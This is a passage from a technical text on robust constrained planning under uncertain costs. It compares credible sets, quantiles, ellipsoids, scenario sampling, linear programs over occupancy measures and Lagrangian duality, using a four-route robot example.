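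Adding hypotheses in order of probability until they reach a fixed total is less sensitive to duplicates than using a threshold, but duplicates can still change the result. With β = 0.90 and h3 split into three versions, h4 ranks above each of them. The planner adds h1, h2 and h4, which total 0.85, and then needs two versions of h3 to get past 0.90. This closes Middle, North and South, so the reward falls from 7 to 3, although only the wording of the hypotheses has changed. The set still has the required probability, which a threshold would not ensure. The obvious remedy is to merge hypotheses that permit the same policies before applying any rule. For near-duplicates, that means choosing how large a difference in cost to ignore.

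Continuous constraints have a related problem. A planner has to compare probability densities instead of probabilities, and a density depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the robot must stay outside a circle of unknown radius r around the gas main, and every radius from 0 to 10 metres is equally likely. The density is 0.1 per metre throughout, so it gives no reason to prefer one radius over another.

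Two programmers with the same beliefs about the gas main can make the robot keep different distances if they describe the circle differently. If one describes it by its area, πr², the density becomes 0.1/(2πr), which is highest for small circles. The highest-density set with 90% of the probability then contains the radii from 0 to 9 metres, and the robot has to keep 9 metres away. If the other describes it by its curvature, 1/r, the density becomes 0.1r², which is highest for large circles. The 90% set then contains the radii from 1 to 10 metres, and the robot has to keep 10 metres away. With 50% sets, the distances are 5 and 10 metres.

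Sets built around the mean have the same weakness. The mean radius is 5 metres, but a circle with the mean area has a radius of 5.8 metres.

A quantile avoids the problem, because a larger circle is stricter whether the programmer measures its radius or its area. Either way, the true radius is at most 9 metres with probability 0.9. Subramanian and colleagues use a quantile, and Liu and colleagues point out that developers can also use its confidence level to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations. However, quantiles work only if the hypotheses can be ordered by strictness. Hypotheses h2 and h3 cannot be ordered this way, because each closes a route that the other leaves open.

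### Covering the truth and being safe

None of this rewording changes the probability that a particular policy satisfies the true constraint. North is open with probability 0.85, however many versions of h3 the list contains.

Suppose the site's owner asks for a probability of at least 0.85 that the robot keeps to the rules. A planner that adds hypotheses in order of probability starts with h1 and h2, which have a total probability of 0.80, and then has to add h3, which brings the total to 0.92. Because North is closed under h3, the robot takes South for a reward of 7. But North also meets the owner's requirement and has a reward of 8, because it is open under h1, h2 and h4, whose probabilities add up to 0.85.

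A credible set that contains the true constraints with the required probability is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) makes this point about confidence sets in general.

The same reasoning gives the best possible choice of set. If a policy is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypotheses it satisfies form a set that holds at least 1 − δ of the posterior, and the policy is robustly feasible for that set. So the best policy that meets the owner's requirement is the best robustly feasible policy across *all* sets with enough probability, while ranking produces only one of these sets. In the example, ranking loses reward when the required probability is above 0.50 and up to 0.67, where Middle would meet the requirement, or above 0.80 and up to 0.85. For all other required probabilities, ranking leads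 to the right route.

Five hypotheses have only 32 subsets, but each additional hypothesis doubles that number, so trying every subset soon becomes impractical. Chou and colleagues instead add a chance constraint to the planning problem, which requires the plan to be safe with probability at least 1 − ε. The optimiser then selects which constraints to satisfy.

An optimiser that may choose which constraints to ignore will ignore those that reduce the reward most relative to their probability. This is correct if the probabilities are correct. But if the probability of h3 should have been 0.25 instead of 0.12, the optimiser will have selected exactly that error and chosen North because of it. Ranking does not use the reward, so it has no tendency to select such errors. When the posterior comes from a rough approximation, or from a guessed β in the likelihood, ranking may be worth the lost unit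 of reward.

### The cost of covering many dimensions

The gap between covering the true constraints and being safe grows with the number of unknown costs. A short calculation gives the size of this gap when the costs are linear in known features.

Let c be the vector of the d unknown costs, one for each feature, and let f be the vector of a policy's feature expectations, as in CoCoRL. The policy's expected cost is fᵀc, and the budget is b. Suppose the posterior for c is Gaussian, with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, which records how uncertain each cost is and how the errors vary together. The usual credible set is the ellipsoid of all c with

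(c − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (c − m) ≤ r²,

where r is just large enough for the ellipsoid to hold 95% of the posterior.

To find the worst cost vector in this set, write c = m + Σ^½u, where u is a vector of length at most r. The policy's cost is then fᵀm + (Σ^½f)ᵀu, which is largest when u has length r and points in the same direction as Σ^½f. The robust constraint therefore becomes

fᵀm + r √(fᵀΣf) ≤ b.

Here fᵀm is the policy's estimated cost and √(fᵀΣf) is the standard deviation of that estimate. The planner has to keep the estimated cost at least r standard deviations below the budget.

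The radius r grows roughly with the square root of d. Under the posterior, the entries of u are d independent standard normal variables, so the squared length of u has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, and r is the square root of that distribution's 95th percentile.

For a single policy, the calculation is much simpler. Its cost fᵀc is one normally distributed number, and it stays within budget with probability at least 0.95 exactly when

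fᵀm + 1.645 √(fᵀΣf) ≤ b.

The dimension has disappeared.

| Unknown costs | Margin with a 95% ellipsoid | Margin for one policy | Chance that a policy at the ellipsoid's limit exceeds its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.645 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 4.28 | 1.645 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 11.15 | 1.645 | less than 10⁻²⁸ |

A policy with an estimated cost of 4, a standard deviation of 1 and a budget of 10 will exceed the budget only if the estimate is too low by more than six standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in a billion. With 10 unknown costs, the policy's worst case within the ellipsoid is 8.28, so the planner accepts it. With 100, the worst case is 15.15, so the planner rejects the policy even though it is almost certainly within budget.

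The ellipsoid is so large because, like other credible sets, it provides a guarantee for every policy at once, although the robot runs only one. The smaller margin also holds for whichever policy the planner chooses, because the posterior is conditioned on the data and the planner's choice depends only on the data.

The table also shows that a set can be large enough to guarantee 95% safety for each policy it accepts, even if it almost certainly misses the true cost function. An ellipsoid with a radius of 1.645 gives this guarantee, but in ten dimensions it contains only about 1.2% of the posterior.

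### Sets that are smaller than credible regions

Gupta (2015), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, developed this observation into a theory. Gupta looks for the smallest convex set such that each decision satisfying every constraint in the set is safe with posterior probability at least 1 − ε. *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024) says that the posterior in this method guides the search among candidate sets rather than shaping the set directly.

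With plenty of data, most posteriors become nearly Gaussian, and Gupta proves that the ellipsoid with the single-policy radius is then essentially the smallest possible set. Any credible region must be larger in at least one direction, by a factor that approaches or exceeds the ratio of the two margins. At a permitted risk of 5%, Gupta gives this ratio as 1.70 in three dimensions, 2.60 in ten and 3.41 in twenty.

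With little data, the posterior may be far from Gaussian, and a smallest set may not exist. Gupta instead uses an ellipsoid with radius √((1 − ε)/ε), which works for any posterior with the given mean and covariance. At a risk of 5%, the radius is 4.36 regardless of the number of unknown costs. With 11 or more unknown costs, this ellipsoid is smaller than the Gaussian 95% ellipsoid, even though it assumes less about the posterior. At a risk of 1%, the radius is 9.95, and the ellipsoid is smaller than the Gaussian 99% ellipsoid only when there are about 70 or more unknown costs.

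These savings depend on the shape of the constraint function. Gupta assumes that it is concave in the unknown parameters, and proves that the size advantage disappears if the set also has to work for even one particular convex quadratic function. Expected costs with known dynamics meet the concavity assumption because they are linear in the unknown costs. A rule that a whole trajectory must avoid an obstacle of unknown position generally violates it, because a path may pass through two possible obstacle positions and miss all those in between, and no concave function can represent that pattern. A planner for that problem would have to return to a credible region or impose the chance constraint directly.

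A full credible region also makes sense if many policies will rely on it. A warehouse might certify a cost set once and then let fifty robots plan with it. If the owner wants a 95% probability that all fifty stay within budget, a margin chosen for a single policy is too small.

Petrik and Russell apply the idea to uncertain transitions. There, the right set depends on the value function (the expected future reward from each state), which in turn depends on the set, so their algorithm alternates between the two. It builds a set large enough for a few candidate value functions and solves the robust problem. If the set isn't large enough for the resulting value function, the algorithm adds that function to the candidates and repeats. The loop may never end, so the planner can stop it and use an ordinary credible set instead.

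In tests from 2019, Petrik and Russell allowed their methods to overestimate the true return in 5% of cases. On a problem with a single decision, ordinary credible sets never overestimated it, so they were too cautious, but the adapted sets did so in the permitted 5% of cases. On problems with many states, the adapted sets never overestimated the return either. Russel and Petrik's earlier version also never overestimated it, although its bounds were tighter than those from credible sets by almost a factor of 2. They attribute the remaining caution partly to dividing the permitted risk among all the states and partly to letting the worst case vary independently from state to state.

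*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) plans without an explicit credible set. At each state, its algorithm takes posterior samples of the transition probabilities, computes the value of an action under each sample, and uses a low percentile of the results. In one example, a single uncertain step earns 0.25 in two outcomes and −1 in a third, rare one. At 80% confidence, the worst model in a credible set gives a guaranteed expected return of only 0.025. The paper reports 0.17 for the percentile itself, though an exact calculation from its posterior gives 0.15. With either figure, the credible set's guarantee leaves out most of the return that the data support.

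The gain varies a lot between problems. Lobo and colleagues measured the 5th percentile of the return over test models. On an inventory problem, their method reached 458, against 370 for ordinary credible sets. On a pest-control problem where all returns are negative, it reached −4,577, against −6,013. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark in which an agent swims along a river, the results were nearly the same, with 68.5 for their method and 67.3 for ordinary credible sets.

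### Boxes and impossible combinations

The shape of a set can matter as much as its size. Suppose ten places have independent unknown costs, each with a standard deviation of 1. A planner can put an upper limit on each cost separately, which gives a box. For all ten limits to hold together with probability 0.95, each has to be 2.57 standard deviations above the mean. The margins for two policies are then:

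| Policy | 95% box | 95% ellipsoid | That policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits one place once | 2.57 | 4.28 | 1.645 |
| Visits each of the ten places once | 25.7 | 13.5 | 5.2 |

The box gives a lower worst-case cost than the ellipsoid for a policy that stays in one place, but a higher one for a policy that spreads its visits. It is higher for the spread-out policy because the box's worst case has all ten costs at their upper limits at once, even though independent errors would mostly cancel out.

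Russel and colleagues improve the shape by weighting the distance so that the set is narrow in the directions that most affect the return. In 2019, weighting raised the return they could guarantee at 95% confidence on RiverSwim from 2,278 to 21,591. Lobo and colleagues later compared weighted and unweighted sets by how well the resulting policies performed, instead of by the guarantee. Weighting made almost no difference on their version of RiverSwim (67.9 against 67.3), but raised the inventory result from 370 to 454. A better shape can therefore improve the guarantee without changing the policy much.

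A rectangular uncertainty set lets the worst case vary independently for each state, or for each state and action, and a box is the simplest example. For costs, this independence can create combinations that no hypothesis contains. The earlier hypotheses about the lawn and the car park can be written as the points (1,0) and (0,1). The smallest box around them is the unit square, and its worst corner is (1,1), where both crossings are costly, although that corner has zero posterior probability.

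The general formula makes the difference plain. Visit frequencies are never negative, so the worst cost in the smallest rectangular set around the hypotheses is

Σ μ(s,a) · max over h of c_h(s,a),

whereas the cautious program needs only

max over h of Σ μ(s,a) c_h(s,a).

Moving the maximum inside the sum can only raise the total, sometimes by a lot. Suppose there are k places, k hypotheses and a budget of 1, and each hypothesis assigns a cost of 1 to a different place and 0 to the rest. A run that crosses every place once costs 1 under each hypothesis, so it is certain to be within budget. Under the box, its cost is k. With fifty places, the planner would reject this run for costing fifty times the budget, with no gain in safety. As before, prohibitions with a budget of zero are the exception.

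Adding weighted averages of the hypotheses does no such harm. For example, a run that crosses both places once costs 1 under (1,0), under (0,1), and under their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). When hypotheses share a budget, a plan's cost under a weighted average of them is the same weighted average of its costs under each, so it can't exceed the largest of those costs. A planner can therefore enforce the whole convex hull of its hypotheses without ruling out any more plans. This also holds when the budgets differ, provided they are averaged with the same weights.

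An ellipsoid can also account for the correlation between the two costs if it uses the full covariance matrix. If the lawn hypothesis and the car-park hypothesis are equally likely, each cost has a variance of 0.25 and their covariance is −0.25. For a run that crosses both places once, the variance of the total is 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 = 0. The run's cost is therefore known exactly, so the ellipsoid adds no margin to it. A planner that keeps only the variances treats the run as uncertain.

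Rectangular sets are common in work on uncertain transitions because, as Russel and colleagues note, the general robust problem is NP-hard (no efficient method is known for all cases), and independence between states and actions makes it tractable. When the dynamics are known and only the costs are uncertain, planning doesn't need that simplification, because each hypothesis adds just one linear inequality to the problem.

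## Computing the policy when the dynamics are known

When the dynamics are known, a planner can find the best robustly feasible policy by linear programming, which maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. Standard software solves such programs quickly even with thousands of variables.

### A linear program over occupancy measures

The planner searches over occupancy measures instead of policies. Let p₀(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′,a′) the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. The program is:

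maximise Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a), subject to

- Σ_a μ(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) μ(s′,a′) for every state s;
- Σ μ(s,a) c_h(s,a) ≤ b_h for every hypothesis h in C;
- μ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action.

*Semi-Infinitely Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same program, up to rescaling, for problems with infinitely many constraints.

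The flow equations in the first line require the visits to each state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Suppose a robot starts at a gate, and at each step it waits with probability one half and otherwise leaves for good. With γ = 0.9, its discounted number of visits to the gate, m, satisfies m = 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × m, so m is 1.82. Half of these, 0.91, are visits where it waits.

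To get the policy back, the planner divides each entry by the total for its state:

π(a | s) = μ(s,a) / Σ_a′ μ(s,a′).

At the gate this gives 0.91/1.82 = 0.5. In a state the robot never visits, the policy can choose any action. The division always recovers the right policy, because the flow equations have exactly one solution for each set of action probabilities when γ is below 1.

Each hypothesis restricts the measures to a half-space. A half-space contains every weighted average of its points, so the feasible set stays convex however many hypotheses the planner adds. A new hypothesis can shrink or empty the set, but it can't create separate regions or local optima for the planner to get stuck in.

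This convexity holds for occupancy measures but not for action probabilities. Suppose a robot can stop at a first junction or continue to a second, where one of the two exits is forbidden. Policy A stops at the first junction and would take the forbidden exit at the second, which it never reaches. Policy B continues and takes the permitted exit. Both are safe. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that continues on half its runs and takes the forbidden exit on half of those, so it breaks the rule on a quarter of its runs. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a policy that also continues on half its runs but always takes the permitted exit, because only B contributes visits to the second junction.

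A robot that remembers its whole past can't do better than the policy this program computes, as long as its memory holds only states and actions. Grand-Clément proves the corresponding result for uncertain rewards, which holds because policies with memory produce exactly the same occupancy measures as policies without it. The result can fail if the robot also observes its rewards. In Grand-Clément's example, one of two actions gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, but the robot doesn't know which is which. If it can't observe rewards, its best guarantee is an expected discounted total of 5 when γ = 0.9, which it gets by tossing a coin at each step. A robot that observes rewards can toss a coin once, learn which action is rewarded, and take that action from then on, for an expected total of 9.5.

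Adding weighted averages of the hypotheses removes this advantage. If both actions might give a reward of 0.5 at every step, nothing the robot learns can raise its guarantee above 5. The planner can therefore enforce the convex hull of its hypotheses without loss only when the policy doesn't learn as it acts. With prohibitions, the robot often has nothing to learn from, because the first signal may be the violation itself.

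### Penalties in place of constraints

To build the Lagrangian dual, give every hypothesis h a multiplier λ_h ≥ 0, which is the price per unit of cost under h, and define

D(λ) = max over π of [ J_r(π) − Σ λ_h ( J_h(π) − b_h ) ].

For any fixed multipliers, D(λ) is the optimal value of an ordinary MDP with reward r − Σ λ_h c_h, plus the constant Σ λ_h b_h. A robustly feasible policy has J_h(π) − b_h ≤ 0 under every hypothesis, so the penalty terms cannot lower its score. D(λ) is therefore at least as high as the reward of every robustly feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize this upper bound.

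For a finite credible set, the lowest bound equals the best reward exactly. The linear program above has a dual linear program, with one variable v(s) for each flow equation and one multiplier for each hypothesis:

minimise Σ p₀(s) v(s) + Σ λ_h b_h, subject to λ_h ≥ 0 and

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) − Σ λ_h c_h(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) v(s′) for every s and a.

With the multipliers fixed, the smallest v that meets these conditions is the value function of the MDP with penalties. The minimum over v is therefore D(λ), and the whole program minimises D(λ) over the multipliers. A linear program and its dual have equal optimal values if the first is feasible and has a finite optimum. Discounting bounds the total reward, so the optimum here is finite, and strong duality holds if a robustly feasible policy exists.

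When C is an infinite set, such as an ellipsoid of cost functions, the existence of finite multipliers requires one more condition, called strict feasibility or Slater's condition. Suppose that C is compact and that costs and budgets vary continuously across it. The condition is that some policy π̄ satisfies J_h(π̄) ≤ b_h − η for every h in C, with a single margin η > 0.

The combined constraint requires the largest excess J_h(π) − b_h over all hypotheses to be at most zero. This largest excess is a convex function of the occupancy measure, so under strict feasibility a standard theorem gives one finite multiplier Λ for it. The largest excess also equals the largest weighted average of the excesses, over all nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The planner therefore solves a max-min problem, maximising over occupancy measures and minimising over weightings. The objective is linear in each,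 so a minimax theorem allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped. Grand-Clément uses the same swap to prove strong duality for convex, compact sets of rewards. The swap requires every hypothesis to share one occupancy measure, which is impossible when the dynamics are uncertain.

The multiplier for an infinite set is thus a weighting over hypotheses, multiplied by an overall strength Λ. The strict margin also limits the strength, because the score of π̄ in the penalised problem can't exceed the optimum:

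Λ ≤ (best robust reward − J_r(π̄)) / η.

Without strict feasibility, the two optimal values still agree because the occupancy measures form a compact set, but the multipliers may have to grow without limit. Suppose a robot takes a shortcut with probability x for a reward of x, and for every θ from 0 to 1, one hypothesis gives the shortcut a cost of θ and a budget of θ². Only x = 0 satisfies every hypothesis's constraint, so the optimal reward is zero. Putting a multiplier of 1/θ on hypothesis θ gives an upper bound of θ on the reward, which approaches zero only as the multiplier goes to infinity.

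Prohibitions never meet the strict condition, because their budget is zero and their cost can't be less than zero. For an infinite family of prohibitions, it is simpler to set μ(s,a) to zero wherever any hypothesis forbids action a in state s.

In an optimal solution, a hypothesis has a positive multiplier only if the policy uses up that hypothesis's whole budget. The multipliers therefore show which hypotheses restrict the plan, and often only a few do. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) plans paths for a robot that has to avoid a hidden sensor, which can stand in one of four places and face one of eight directions. Of the 32 possible cost functions, four had 99% of the weight (0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.11). The paper's program minimises the largest cost instead of respecting budgets, but its dual variables have the same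 meaning as the multipliers here.

### The four routes with a budget of 0.2

Suppose the site's owner relaxes the prohibitions and accepts an expected violation of 0.2 under each hypothesis. The robot may then use a closed route on at most one run in five, whichever hypothesis in the set is true.

If the planner enforces h1 to h4, Middle, North and South can each have a probability of at most 0.2, and the Long way takes the remaining 0.4. The reward is 2 + 1.6 + 1.4 + 1.2 = 6.2. Adding h5 limits the three shorter routes to a combined probability of 0.2. The robot then takes Middle with probability 0.2 and the Long way with probability 0.8, for a reward of 2 + 2.4 = 4.4.

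The dual solution has multipliers of 7, 5 and 4 on h2, h3 and h4 in the first case, and a multiplier of 7 on h5 in the second.

| Route | Reward | Probability, h1–h4 | Reward after penalty | Probability, h1–h5 | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 10 | 0.2 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0.2 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| North | 8 | 0.2 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 0 | 8 − 7 = 1 |
| South | 7 | 0.2 | 7 − 4 = 3 | 0 | 7 − 7 = 0 |
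| Long way | 3 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.8 | 3 |

The dual value is the best reward after penalties plus 0.2 times the sum of the multipliers. For h1 to h4 this is 3 + 0.2 × 16 = 6.2, and with h5 it is 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.4. Both match the rewards of the actual plans. The sum of the multipliers also equals its upper limit in both cases. The Long way earns 3 and stays 0.2 below every budget, so the multipliers can add up to at most (6.2 − 3)/0.2 = 16 in the first case and (4.4 − 3)/0.2 = 7 in the second.

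Each multiplier is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as that constraint's budget is raised. With h1 to h4 enforced, raising the budget for h2 from 0.20 to 0.21 moves 1% of runs from the Long way to Middle and adds 0.07 to the reward. The multipliers don't depend on how likely the hypotheses are. With all five enforced, h5 can have the only nonzero multiplier, even though its posterior probability is only 0.03. An engineer who wants a better plan should look for evidence against h5, since ruling it out would add 1.8 to the reward.

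The multipliers in the second case are not unique. The plan also uses up the whole budget for h2, and multipliers of 2 on h2 and 5 on h5 give the same dual value of 4.4. The multiplier on h5 can range from 5 to 7, and the two ends measure the effect of changing its budget slightly. If the owner tightens the budget, the robot loses trips by Middle, at 7 per unit. Loosening it gains only 5 per unit, because h2 still limits Middle and the extra trips go by North.

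The planner also has to use the constraints to find the correct probability of each route, because the multipliers alone don't determine the policy. With h1 to h4 enforced, all four routes are worth exactly 3 after penalties, so a planner that only maximises the penalised reward might send every run down Middle.

### When the set of hypotheses is too large to list

Some large sets don't need to be listed because there is a formula for the worst hypothesis, such as the margin of r standard deviations for an ellipsoid. Replacing the features with the occupancy measure in that formula gives a second-order cone program, which standard software also solves. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) treats uncertain rewards similarly, with a regularising term on the visit frequencies.

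For a polytope, meaning a bounded set with flat sides, Grand-Clément recommends taking the dual of the search for the worst case. Suppose up to 10 of 50 places are forbidden, each crossing of a forbidden place costs 1, and the budget is b. There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten places. The worst choice for a given policy is the ten places that it visits most, so the constraint limits the sum of the ten largest visit frequencies μ_i. Duality turns this into a few linear conditions: there must be numbers z ≥ 0 and y_i ≥ 0 with

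y_i + z ≥ μ_i for each place i, and 10z + Σ y_i ≤ b.

This adds 51 variables and 51 inequalities, not counting the sign conditions, and rules out exactly the same policies as the 10 billion separate constraints.

When no formula exists, the planner can start with a few hypotheses and add others as needed. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) describes a method that solves the program for the current list of hypotheses, adds the hypothesis whose constraint the solution violates most, and repeats until the largest violation is small enough.

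With the budget of 0.2 and only h1 on the list, the first solution is Middle, which has a reward of 10 and exceeds the budgets for h2 and h5 by 0.8 each. If the planner adds h2, the next solution takes Middle with probability 0.2 and North with probability 0.8, for a reward of 8.4. The largest violation is now 0.8, under h5. After adding h5, the planner gets the final plan, with a reward of 4.4, and finds no violations, so it never has to add h3 or h4.

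The reward of the solution at each round is an upper bound on the final reward, because the solution has to satisfy fewer constraints. Mutapcic and Boyd also give a way to stop early with a safe plan, by mixing the current solution with a strictly feasible one. After the second round above, the robot could choose at the start of each run between the current plan, with probability 0.2, and the Long way, with probability 0.8. This safe policy exactly meets the budget for h5 and earns 4.08, so the best reward lies between 4.08 and 8.4.

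In their 2009 simulations, about ten rounds were typically enough. When each round started from the previous solution, the total optimisation effort was three or four times that of a single problem without uncertainty, not counting the searches for the worst case. Those searches are the method's weak point, although with known dynamics each one maximises a linear function of the cost vector, which is easy over a polytope or an ellipsoid. If the hypotheses are the parameters of a neural network, the search may miss the worst one, so the final policy is not guaranteed to be robustly feasible.

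Zhang and colleagues adapt this method to MDPs with a continuum of constraints, and one of their examples is a cost function with unknown parameters. They also bound the number of rounds. Costs change only gradually with the parameters, so a policy that satisfies the constraints for every hypothesis on the list nearly satisfies them for sufficiently similar hypotheses too. Each new hypothesis must therefore be at least some minimum distance from all earlier ones, and a bounded set can hold only a limited number of points that far apart. The bound grows like (1/ε)^m, where m is the number of parameters and ε is the permitted error. For a circular danger zone of unknown centre and radius, m is 3, so halving the error multiplies the bound by eight.

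Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in theory this method is no better than laying a fixed grid over the parameters. In their 2023 experiments, however, it was far more efficient than a grid, and they suspect that the bound is loose. That seems likely, since the bound allows for hypotheses spread across the entire set, while the search is only for those that the current policy violates.

McMahan and colleagues handle large sets differently. Their first algorithm keeps a list of policies. At each step it finds the worst weighting of the cost functions for that list, runs a fast ordinary planner on the weighted average cost, and adds the resulting policy to the list. Their second algorithm builds up a list of cost functions as well, which helps when there are many of them. For example, an opponent who can place two sensors among 100 positions has 4,950 cost functions to choose from. In 2003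 these algorithms were at least ten times faster than solving the full linear program.

### Sampling hypotheses and enforcing them all

A planner that can draw samples from the posterior doesn't need to search for the worst hypothesis. In the scenario approach, it draws N hypotheses independently and finds the best policy that satisfies them all. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, state how many are enough:

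N ≥ (2/ε) ( ln(1/β) + d ).

Here d is the number of optimisation variables. With probability at least 1 − β over the draws, the hypotheses that the solution violates have a total probability of at most ε. The theorem requires no structure beyond convexity, and the program over occupancy measures is convex.

Campi and colleagues apply this to a controller with two adjustable gains and a bound on its output variance, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives N = 5,206. The formula is a simplified form of an exact condition on binomial probabilities, which requires only about 2,900 samples here. The number of samples depends only weakly on β, which appears inside a logarithm, but strongly on the number of variables, d. An MDP with 100 states and four actions has 400 entries in its occupancy measure and 100 flow equations, which leaves d = 300. The same ε and β then require 64,606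 samples.

The guarantee applies to the policy itself, so the planner doesn't need a credible set. Splitting a hypothesis into several versions also makes no difference, because the sample contains them in proportion to their total probability. However, the theorem requires independent draws from the posterior. Most samplers for complicated posteriors produce chains of correlated draws, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

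Sampling can also be more cautious than the owner asked for. In the four-route example, with ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula requires 673 samples. The chance that none of them is h5 is about one in a billion, so the planner almost certainly enforces all five hypotheses and earns a reward of 4.4. Enforcing only h1 to h4, which have a total probability of 0.97, would satisfy a 95% requirement and earn 6.2. Drawing more samples than the formula requires makes the planner even more cautious, because it brings in less and less likely hypotheses.

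Later work reduces the dependence on d by assessing the risk after the program is solved. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) describes a bound that depends on the size of the smallest subset of the sampled hypotheses that would give the same policy on its own. With 1,000 samples, β = 10⁻⁶ and a subset of three, the hypotheses that the policy violates have a total probability of at most about 2.5%. For the MDP with 300 free variables, the earlier formula would guarantee only that this probability is at most 63% with the same number of samples.

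Carè and colleagues extend this bound to properties that the planner did not enforce. Suppose the planner used a budget of 0.2 and the owner now asks how likely the expected violation is to exceed 0.1. The planner can answer without new samples by counting the sampled hypotheses under which the expected violation exceeds 0.1, plus any other determining hypotheses. If it exceeds 0.1 under the three determining hypotheses and 12 others, the count is 15 and the bound is about 4.7%.

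### Gradient steps and convex MDPs

For large problems, many planners adjust the policy directly in small steps. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, a 2026 paper by Kitamura and colleagues, shows when this works for cost-robust problems. The paper first proves that cost-robust MDPs are equivalent to convex MDPs, in which the agent minimises a convex function of its occupancy measure.

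The worst-case cost is convex because it is the largest of several linear functions. Conversely, a convex function is the maximum of its tangents, and each tangent can serve as a cost function. For example, a robot might choose a route once and want to minimise x², where x is its probability of choosing Middle. The tangent to x² at θ is 2θx − θ², which is the expected cost if Middle costs 2θ − θ² and every other route costs −θ². The largest expected cost over all θ from 0 to 1 is x², reached at θ = x, so minimising x² is the same as minimising the worst-case cost over this family of cost functions. In longer problems, a cost per step can replace the constant −θ², because the total discounted number of steps is the same for every policy.

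Kitamura and colleagues study projected subgradient descent. At each update, it finds the hypothesis with the highest cost, changes the action probabilities in the direction that lowers this cost fastest, and restores them to valid probabilities. The cost is not a convex function of the action probabilities, so the method could get stuck at a poor policy. They prove that it doesn't when only the costs are uncertain and every state has a positive starting probability. The second condition matters because a policy's gradient contains no information about states the robot never reaches.

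The number of updates needed for an error of ε grows like 1/ε⁴, compared with 1/ε for an ordinary MDP. The bound also contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻¹⁸, which is 10¹⁸ at γ = 0.9. This is too large to be useful for planning a computation, so the bound is best read as a proof that the method can't get trapped. Kitamura and colleagues leave open whether the rate can be improved. The guarantee does not hold when the transitions are uncertain.

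Their result applies to minimising the largest cost, whereas the cautious program maximises reward within budgets. To use the result, a planner can pick a target reward v and minimise the largest of v − J_r(π) and all the excesses J_h(π) − b_h. If the minimum is at most zero, some robustly feasible policy earns at least v, and the planner can try a higher target, and otherwise a lower one. Halving the range of possible targets 20 times narrows it from 10, for example, to about 0.00001. Because each minimisation is approximate, the final policy may exceed its budgets slightly unless the planner tightens them first.

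### Deterministic policies and neural networks

Many organisations would rather not deploy a randomised policy. Grand-Clément notes that a random choice of treatment is hard to explain to doctors because it delegates part of the decision to a random number generator. In the four-route example with a budget of 0.2, a robot that must always take the same route has to take the Long way, because every other route has a cost of 1 under some hypothesis. Its reward is 3, compared with 6.2 or 4.4 for a robot that may randomise.

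Strong duality fails for deterministic policies. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic optimal policy, so restricting the robot to deterministic policies does not change the dual value. This value is 6.2 with h1 to h4 and 4.4 with all five hypotheses, and the duality gaps are 3.2 and 1.4. The planner can also no longer use the linear program, because deterministic policies correspond only to corners of the set of occupancy measures, not to averages of those corners. With 100 states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10⁶⁰.

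Restricting the robot to deterministic policies loses no reward when every hypothesis is a prohibition, because the planner can delete the forbidden actions and solve an ordinary MDP. With positive budgets, some optimal policy randomises in at most as many states as there are hypotheses whose budgets it uses up. This policy lies at a corner of the feasible set, where the number of positive entries in the occupancy measure is at most the number of visited states plus the number of those hypotheses. If the policy uses up three budgets in an MDP with 100 states, it randomises in at most three states. An engineer could inspect those states and decide whether a fixed choice there is worth the lost reward.

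Neural networks lose convexity for a different reason. A network with a fixed design can represent only some policies, and the average of two occupancy measures it can produce may be one that it can't. The guarantee of Kitamura and colleagues doesn't apply to networks because it covers policies in which the probability of each action in each state can be adjusted separately. The original scenario theorem doesn't apply either, since it requires convexity. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extend the scenario approach to non-convex problems and general decision rules, and the bound that Carè and colleagues use also covers such rules. Both versions require a training procedure that leaves the policy unchanged when hypotheses it already satisfies are added, and changes the policy when a hypothesis it violates is added. Ordinary network training may not meet this condition, because it uses random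 starting points and early stopping.

Zhang and colleagues give a second algorithm for policies of this kind. At each iteration, it estimates the policy's costs from simulated runs and looks for the most violated constraint. If the violation is above a tolerance, the algorithm updates the network to reduce that cost. Otherwise, it updates the network to increase the reward. It returns a policy chosen at random from the iterations that were within tolerance. The guarantee allows a violation of up to 2ε plus a term for the network's approximation error, which contains the factor (1 − γ)^(−3/2), or 1,000 at γ = 0.99. More computation reduces ε but not the approximation error, so a planner that uses a network has to check the finished policy against the hypotheses again.

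## Why Lagrangian duality can fail when the dynamics are uncertain

When the dynamics are known, a planner can replace the constraints with multipliers without changing the optimal value, because every hypothesis applies its costs to the same occupancy measure. When the dynamics are uncertain, each total can have its worst case under a different transition model. The dual value can then exceed the reward of any feasible policy.

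### Different worst cases for the reward and the constraint

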